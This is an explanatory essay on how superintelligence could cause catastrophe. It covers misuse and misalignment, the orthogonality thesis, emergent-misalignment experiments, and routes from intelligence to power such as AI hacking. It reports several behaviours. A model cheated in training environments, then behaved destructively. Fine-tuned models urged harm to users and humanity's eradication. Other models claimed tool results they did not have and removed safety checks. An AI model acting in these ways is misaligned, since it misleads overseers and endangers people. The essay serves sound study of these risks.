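# Superintelligence as a weapon: how the danger is usually explained

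## What superintelligence means and the two ways it is said to cause catastrophe

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some AI researchers and company heads think that building one could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, summarises the usual explanation in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer for general readers. Either the AI is "programmed to do something devastating", or people give it a beneficial task and it "develops a destructive method for achieving its goal".

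The Institute's example of an AI programmed to devastate is autonomous weapons, which select and kill human targets without a human decision. In the wrong hands they could cause mass casualties, and an arms race in them could lead to a war that nobody chose. To keep an enemy from switching its weapons off, an army would make them hard for anyone to switch off, including itself. The Institute grants that this danger already exists with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, so superintelligence would make it worse but isn't necessary for it. The example also combines deliberate harm with loss of control, because the owner wants the weapon to kill but ends up unable to stop it.

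To illustrate how a beneficial task can go wrong, the Institute imagines a passenger who asks an obedient intelligent car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car does literally what was asked, and the passenger arrives chased by helicopters and covered in vomit. On a larger scale, a superintelligent system running an ambitious geoengineering project might wreck the ecosystem as a side effect and treat human attempts to stop it as a threat to be met. Someone who runs a hydroelectric project has no grudge against ants but will still drown them if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded, and the Institute wants humanity never to be in the ants' position.

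This leads to its best-known claim, that we should worry about competence, not malevolence. A system that is extremely good at reaching its goals is dangerous if those goals conflict with ours, whether or not it feels anything about us. This seems right as a reply to films about evil robots, but it is incomplete as a summary of both scenarios, because in the weapons example the person who deploys the weapons is malevolent. The car is also a doubtful guide to superintelligence, since a system that outperformed people at understanding people would know that the passenger hoped to arrive clean. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), that people could use a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request. Whether such a system would act on what it understood remains an open question, and the example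 of a car that takes words literally does little to answer it.

### Terms

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which did more than any other work to spread the argument, defines its subject as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His 2003 paper had set the bar at the best human brains, and listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence would surpass them. On that definition the chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, since it was good at one thing. Nor does a corporation or the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. (Nobody can have a conversation with "the scientific community".)

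Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding than superintelligence. It means a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, but usage varies widely. The Institute's explainer reserves the term for AI that would outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task, which is close to what Bostrom means by superintelligence. Two people who predict different dates for AGI may therefore have different systems in mind.

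Alignment, in the narrow sense used here, is the degree to which a system tries to do what its designers or users want, whether or not what they want is good. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its designers or users did not want it to have. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. The Institute's two scenarios correspond roughly to misuse and misalignment.

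Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can result from misalignment or, as the weapons example shows, from a project that began as deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the report similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as those on the labour market. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability.

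### How today's models get their goals

The Institute points out that a machine can have a goal without being conscious of one. For example, the easiest way to explain a heat-seeking missile's path is to say that its goal is to hit the target. Engineers wrote the missile's guidance rule, but nobody writes an equivalent rule for a large language model, the kind of system behind today's leading AI. The word "programmed" is therefore misleading in both scenarios.

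Training starts with a neural network, in effect a very large collection of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through it. At each point the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the word that did come next more probable. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. To keep the average low across a large share of everything people have written, the network has to learn grammar, facts, and how all sorts of characters talk and behave.

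Post-training comes next. The model attempts tasks or answers questions, and human raters, other models or automatic checks score the results. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers shape the model's conduct at this stage, and according to IISD's summary of the safety report, techniques applied after the initial training have also driven recent improvements in capability.

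Nobody enters a goal at either stage. Developers choose the text and the scoring, and training strengthens whatever internal tendencies score well. Different tendencies can earn the same score during training and lead to different behaviour afterwards. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the process as closer to growing something than to building it. He writes that Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then took up other destructive behaviour, apparently because it now classed itself as a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude that it should cheat, because doing so would help them understand the environments.

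Experts disagree about what goals this process produces. Amodei thinks that pre-training leaves a model with a wide range of humanlike personas, and that post-training mostly selects among them. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, is more pessimistic. In lectures published as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. The difference matters for the misalignment scenario because a model with a mostly decent persona and a model that wants high scores could look much the same until they had real power.

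In the misuse scenario, "programming" a model for devastation would normally mean giving it instructions in plain language or training it further. In the misalignment scenario, the designers reward one thing and get another. The Future of Life Institute partly acknowledges the problem with the word "programmed". Its later page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still refers to an AI "programmed to do something altruistic", but the next sentence warns that nobody, including the creators of these systems, understands how they work.

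### History of the explanation

The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. According to Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, arguing that a good enough machine could design a better one and that the resulting "explosion" would lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

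Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave the misalignment scenario something close to its modern form. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he discussed draughts-playing programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning and play. He concluded that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and that once a machine learns, its designer no longer effectively understands how it reaches its decisions. He also worried that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may realise too late that they should have stopped it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. In another, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points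 even though the country does not survive. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Gizmodo notes that discussions of AI rarely leave out a passage from Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, could design still better machines. It would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit that condition. Good nevertheless favored building such a machine, and his paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on doing so early.

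Versions of both of the Institute's scenarios appear in Bostrom's 2003 paper. The creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goals. He illustrated the mistake with a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal of friendliness, because he thought a system with a clearly identified top goal would have no reason to change it. Current training methods offer no obvious way to write in such a goal, which makes his argument much less reassuring. Like Good, he wanted superintelligence to be built. He argued that it could reduce other dangers, such as war with advanced nanotechnology, and concluded that the safest course was to develop it with great care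 and as soon as possible.

### Amodei's version

Amodei avoids the word "superintelligence" and writes about "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including giving directions to people and ordering materials. It works on its own on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computing resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Bostrom's 2003 definition would arguably exclude a country for the same reason that it excludes the scientific community. Much of the danger Amodei has in mind comes from the number, speed and coordination of the copies, and does not require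 any single mind to be unimaginably intelligent.

He then asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere around 2027. Three of the five parts of his answer correspond to the Institute's scenarios.

| Amodei's category | The fear | Corresponding scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | The country has hostile goals of its own and comes to dominate the world | Misalignment |
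| Misuse for destruction | Terrorists or other rogue actors use its inhabitants to cause far more destruction | Misuse by individuals or small groups |
| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator or a company controls it and gains dominant power | Misuse by a powerful organisation |
| Economic disruption | It trades peacefully, and causes mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth | Neither |
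| Indirect effects | Its inventions change the world too fast for societies to stay stable | Neither |

The match in the first row is only approximate. The Institute's story requires a beneficial task and a bad method, whereas Amodei also allows for models that pick up the idea of rebellion from science fiction in their training data, or that take a moral principle to a murderous extreme. Both can happen without anyone asking for something that leads to them. The usual explanation leaves out the last two rows, which describe serious harm in which no person or machine aims at anything destructive.

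### Forecasts, 2015 and 2026

According to the Institute's explainer, AI researchers polled at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico gave a median guess of 2045 for human-level AI, though some guessed hundreds of years. The explainer said that most people who worried about superhuman AI thought it was at least decades away, and that the case for starting safety research was that it might take decades too. Those estimates are now dated, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had expected less progress than occurred, professional-grade forecasters had underestimated it even more, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

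As of December 2026 no publicly known system meets Bostrom's definition, but AI now does work that few people in 2015 expected to see so soon. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November. The same month, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Its main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the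 chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Christiano thinks that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. The best-documented dissent is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses internal company data. On real work, it reports, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks more than 30 times as long. These figures do not refute METR's estimate, since AI can still speed up research by doing many short tasks, but they make it less certain that the speed-up will continue to full automation.

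### The chain of claims

The usual explanation requires four claims to be true. First, ability is separate from goals, so a very capable system need not have good ones (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis). Second, ability brings power, perhaps enough for a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Third, a harmful goal gets into the system, either from a person who wants harm or from faulty design. Fourth, the safeguards that should catch the problem fail. Instrumental convergence makes the third claim easier to satisfy. It is the idea that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, so even a harmless-looking goal could lead to harm.

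How strong each claim has to be depends on the conclusion. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the 2014 book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives the conclusion that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. Amodei rejects anything that strong. He says pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof and wrongly picture a model as pursuing one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Yet he accepts that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability are together a recipe for existential danger, and that the probability is high enough to justify considerable sacrifice. His conclusion requires each claim to be true often enough to worry about, while Bostrom's requires the claims to describe what normally happens when people build such a system. An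 example of a model behaving badly in a laboratory is therefore much better evidence for the claims Amodei needs than for those Bostrom needs.

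## Why high ability does not guarantee good goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than people would not necessarily be wise enough to see that a world full of paperclips is not worth having.

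Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which leaves out much of what people call wisdom. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man might still be a superb planner, and planning matters most for predicting what a system will do to the world.

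The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong (2013), a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but concedes that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for any agent to use. Neither danger scenario depends on such goals.

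### Possible, easy or likely

People use the word "orthogonality" for at least three claims: that any pairing of ability and goal is possible, that such pairings are easy to build, and that training gives an AI no tendency towards good goals. Bostrom argues for the first, and says in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might not be easy in practice. He also makes a claim about ease when he says that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

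*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers move from a claim about what is possible to the much stronger conclusion that alignment is extremely unlikely. It attributes this partly to the name, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and points out the same ambiguity in Armstrong's paper. The criticism is fair, because showing that an outcome is possible does not show that it is likely. Armstrong himself says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for the machines people could build.

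For the misuse scenario to work, it must be possible, and at least somewhat easy, for someone to turn a capable system towards a harmful end. Training does not have to be neutral about goals, because a determined person might be able to override even a strong tendency towards good conduct.

The misalignment scenario, by contrast, depends on training being an unreliable way to produce good goals. It becomes less plausible if every goal is easy to install, because a well-meaning team would then install a good one. So an argument that suggests an AI's goals are easy to set supports the fear of misuse but weakens the fear of misalignment. Someone who holds both fears has to think that harmful goals are easier to install than good ones. Bostrom's remark about the sand-counter is a claim of this kind, but it looks doubtful for language models, which pick up something like human values from text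 much more readily than a goal of counting sand.

Companies train today's models to be helpful and honest, and the models mostly are, so it is not literally true that training gives no tendency towards good goals. The misalignment scenario requires only that this tendency might fail in a system powerful enough for the failure to be catastrophic.

### Swapping the goal

The philosophical argument that a highly capable machine could have bad goals goes back to David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On this view, the belief that a plan would kill a million people gives someone a reason to drop it only if they do not want those people dead. If Hume was right, a machine could know every fact and still have any goal.

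Bostrom draws on Hume but gives three reasons the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. High intelligence might not lead to such beliefs. Or a machine might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and it could still pursue any goal.

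Armstrong's case is closer to engineering. In the textbook design, an AI has a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score, and separate machinery that looks for the action with the highest expected score. Anyone who can edit the program can replace the rule, and the machinery will serve the new one equally well. Suppose that a program has to choose among three plans for ending a city's traffic jams, and that it predicts these (invented) benefits and harms:

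| Plan | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus twice harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retime the traffic lights | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Demolish a neighbourhood for a motorway | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Close every bridge | 3 | 9 | −15 |

The program always predicts the results of each plan, computes its score, and chooses the plan with the highest score. If the score is benefit minus twice harm, it retimes the traffic lights, the safest of the three plans. If the score is harm, it closes the bridges. Its predictions are identical in both cases, and it uses the same knowledge of harm to avoid the worst plan in the first case and to find it in the second. If the designer forgot about harm and scored only benefit, the program would choose the motorway. The usual misalignment story is closer to this last case than to a program that seeks harm.

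*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes a real case close to this example. Urbina's company used an AI system to look for new drugs, and the system normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. The researchers reversed this so that it favored toxic molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the system proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and many new, potentially toxic molecules. Urbina told the magazine that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before". A list of predicted molecules is far from a weapon, but the case clearly shows that the same search can serve opposite goals.

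The drug system is weaker evidence about language models, because it had an explicit preference for the researchers to reverse and language models don't. Armstrong accepts that neural networks, like people, lack a neat utility function, and he has a different argument for them. He imagines an oracle, an AI that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. He then connects it to a much simpler system, which can have any goal. That system asks the oracle about each available action and takes the one that best serves its goal. Together, the two form a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis would have to claim that nobody could ever build the oracle, or that it would stop working when a system with the wrong goal asked the questions.

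He also argues that every superintelligence would end up with the same morality only if an immoral designer who knew about this convergence, and did everything possible to prevent it, failed every time. He quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

These arguments strongly support the possibility of separating goals from ability, but they are less informative about how much efficiency a system would lose as a result. *Orthogonality is expensive*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that complete separation is one extreme of a trade-off, because a system able to serve every goal equally well gives up the efficiency of specialising. If so, ability and goals will be partly entangled in real systems, and changing a system's goals may reduce its ability, by an amount that experiments can measure.

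### Would a superintelligence see what is right?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are correct, perhaps a mind much more capable than ours would discover the moral truth, as it would discover new mathematics, and then act on it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is not enough to guarantee that a superintelligent machine would have good goals. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to find out what the moral truth is (he calls this cognitivism), and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it (internalism). Philosophers dispute all three. If internalism is false, a machine could work out that killing everyone is morally wrong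 and still do it because its goal is to win at the board game Go.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could survive even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, since a brilliant planner might lack some faculty that full understanding requires. *The domain of orthogonality*, a critical post, replies that self-motivating moral truths would rule out many of the supposed combinations of ability and goals. This objection seems right for superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. A system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains ought to exceed them at moral reasoning too, and the word "virtually" is weak grounds for an exception. The possibility claim therefore depends, at the highest levels of ability, on at least one of Häggström's three conditions being false.

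Even a superintelligence that obeyed the true morality would be safe for us only if that morality favoured our survival. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have reason to convert all available matter, including human beings, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

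*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes a more down-to-earth objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis cannot regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". This counts against the claim that ability brings no tendency towards good goals, but not against the claim that a highly able agent could have bad ones. Even among people the tendency is unreliable. Armstrong's list of eminent scientists includes both Darwin and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. Education also works on people who mostly start out with some sympathy for others, which a machine may lack.

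### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to ends, can go with any goal, and that a superintelligence would be out of human control. They deny that these two premises establish an existential risk, because they think the premises refer to different kinds of intelligence. In their view, an AI that could take over the world would need general intelligence like ours, only more of it. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing, which merely instrumental intelligence lacks. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, since the point is for both of them to have fun.

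Some critics of the usual story imagine a massively improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. In that story, the program can realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The critics ask why it would not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström answers that the machine could consider the thought but would reject it as false. For a machine whose only goal is to win, "more important" can only mean "leads to more wins". He makes the same point about a paperclip maximiser that considers devoting itself to ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would lead to fewer of them. It would change its goal only in odd circumstances, for instance if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it for refusing and offered it a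 mountain of paperclips for switching.

This reply works well for a machine with one clear and stable final goal. Häggström admits that assuming such a machine is somewhat circular, since the possibility of stable final goals is part of the theory he is defending. A language model may be nothing like this, because training may leave it with a mix of partly conflicting dispositions. It would then have several standards to judge by, as people do, and reflection could easily change its goals, for better or worse. Häggström reports Armstrong's suggestion that goals might drift towards a limited number of resting points, more than the one a moral realist hopes for but far fewer than the thesis allows. Designers would then have to make sure that a system starts near a good resting point.

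This dispute barely affects the misuse scenario, because Müller and Cannon grant that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Values from human writing

Probably the best objection to the idea that training gives no tendency towards good goals is that language models learn from human writing, and it would be surprising if they learned the grammar and none of the values. In 2012 it was natural to picture an AI as a planner with a goal that somebody had typed in. In his paper, Bostrom similarly allows that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though he warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

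But not all human values are good. Armstrong's survey of human motivation includes religious saints, firefighters, serial killers and the many people who once enjoyed watching public torture. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate all of them, so it matters how firmly later training restricts it to the decent ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally found evidence that this restriction can be weak.

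### Emergent misalignment

Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. So the flaws alone were not the cause. The effect seemed to depend on what inserting them unasked implied about the assistant.

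Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to models fine-tuned on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each. They asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money fast, a model fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it took three quarters.

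To find out why, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separated the model's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns. One of them, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. They think fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad persona because that makes the bad advice more probable, and the persona's other behaviors then appear too. This fits Amodei's picture of a model with many personas.

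In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. The models may therefore have picked up these patterns from us as well.

Did the models stay as able as before? Domingues and colleagues ran the most systematic test, with eight models, thirteen fine-tuning sets and 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They measured each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

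Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 thus gives a Δ of 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached less of Qwen's unusual architecture. On tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, six of the eight models finished within 1.7 percentage points of their starting scores. Ministral lost 6.7 points, so some of its Δ may be due to lost ability. That explanation is less likely for Llama-3.3-70B, which had a Δ of 0.306 and lost 1.7 points.

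The models did lose some ability, though. The share of coherent answers fell in all eight, by as much as 26.5 points. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time but stayed 99 per cent coherent, so this loss is not inevitable. But these tests are short, and none shows that a misaligned model could still carry out a long and difficult project.

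Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on the insecure-code set scored 0.00 on the original study's eight questions, although they did become more discriminatory. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment appeared or disappeared depending on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. This shrank the effect by about half on average.

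Li and colleagues reject the villain explanation. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples in the internal activity of the *original* model, and found that the closer questions drew more evil answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. This pattern did not appear when they instructed a model to play an evil character. By contrast, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three separately misaligned versions of one base model and found that three of the five most important attention heads (components that move information between words) were the same in each. That suggests some shared machinery, at least within one family of models. Both accounts may be partly right, but the difference matters in practice. Developers can look for a villain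 inside the model and suppress it, but there may be no single thing to find if bad behaviour just spreads to whatever resembles the bad examples.

The experiments partly support the orthogonality thesis. Training a model on a few thousand examples can make its conduct much worse while leaving most of its test scores about the same. This is good evidence that a capable model can behave badly, and that it can take little training to make it do so. It is less clear that the models acquired new goals, because most of the evidence consists of answers to questions, and a model that talks like a villain may have no lasting aim.

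The traits also tended to move together. If every combination were equally easy to reach, training on insecure code would have produced only insecure code. The traits did not always match, since Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall score often differed considerably in how deceptive or discriminatory they were. Still, bad traits tended to bring other bad traits with them, and the same seems to hold for good ones. After Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The same number of correct health answers reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent. This clustering should make it harder to produce by accident a superintelligence with excellent manners and one monstrous goal, provided that it still holds in far more capable systems.

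Clustering also means that a small fault in training can spread, sometimes to behavior that nobody is testing. Wang and colleagues tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, one of them through reinforcement learning. Both scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but they had become more likely to claim results from tools they did not have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task.

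## How intelligence could become the power to do harm

A system with terrible goals does little damage if all it can do is think, so both danger scenarios also assume that intelligence brings power. The usual argument is that people are more intelligent than chimpanzees and largely decide what happens to them, so something far more intelligent than people could decide what happens to us. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, adds that human ability is not the upper limit.

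The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have had roughly their present brains for most of the history of the species, and for most of that time they had very little power. Their power grew as they accumulated knowledge, tools, and institutions that let strangers work together. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because he is the best planner on Earth.

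A superintelligence would therefore need tools and cooperation as well as intelligence. It would not have to start from nothing, though, since it would have read much of what people have written, and many of our tools are connected to the internet. Explanations of the danger are often vague about how it would get from there to a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts, so this section goes through the possible routes one at a time.

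### Speed and copying

The simplest route is to turn chips and electricity into labour. It takes decades to raise and train a human expert, but anyone with a trained model and enough chips can run another copy immediately. If a million copies each think at ten times human speed, they do as much thinking as ten million people who never sleep.

The number of chips limits the number of copies. Amodei grants that the physical world, or the software a model has to work with, may respond too slowly for the model to use its full speed. A formula that engineers know as Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and *k* the number of times faster the AI thinks:

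speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Suppose a project is 80 per cent thinking and 20 per cent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes it 4.8 times faster, so a year's work takes about eleven weeks. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only a few more days. If the project is 99 per cent thinking, as some software projects nearly are, the same AI finishes a year's work in about a week.

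The formula assumes a fixed set of experiments, though a clever enough system might need fewer of them or run many at the same time. Still, it suggests that AI will gain power fastest where the job can be done entirely on a computer.

### Research

Research turns this labour into discoveries, including weapons and better AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can already make major discoveries in a field that needs little except thought. AI research suits AI nearly as well because its experiments also run on computers, although they compete with the AI for chips.

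Other kinds of research are slower. Somebody would still have had to make and test the molecules that Urbina's drug-discovery system proposed. Building a newly designed missile takes a factory with machine tools, skilled staff and parts from many suppliers. Any of these can cause delays. They also make the project visible, because suppliers and inspectors may ask what the parts are for.

Information can be scarce too. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay that questions whether a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, describes a hypothetical mind with unlimited computing power that is still subject to the laws of physics. No lesser system could do anything that this mind could not. If two theories about how a drug affects people fit the existing data equally well, for example, someone has to give people the drug and wait to find out which is right, however intelligent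 the system is. This argument shows that there are limits, but not that they are low enough to keep us safe, because a system that needed ten experiments where people need a thousand would still be far ahead.

### Hacking

Hacking is the best-measured route, since a break-in either works or fails and testers can repeat it as often as they like. The attacker needs computing time and a way to reach the target. If the attack succeeds, the attacker controls someone else's computers and any data, money or machinery they handle. Hacking takes two skills that are easy to confuse. One is finding a flaw in the software, and the other is developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of the flaw.

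Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave selected organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first.

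Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability in two ways in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The first set of tests required the model to break into a system and find a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, and no model could complete any of these before April 2025. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It was still improving when it reached the Institute's limit on computing, so an attacker with more computing might do better.

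The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not tell from the tests whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In July, however, OpenAI's agents did break into a real company, the AI platform Hugging Face.

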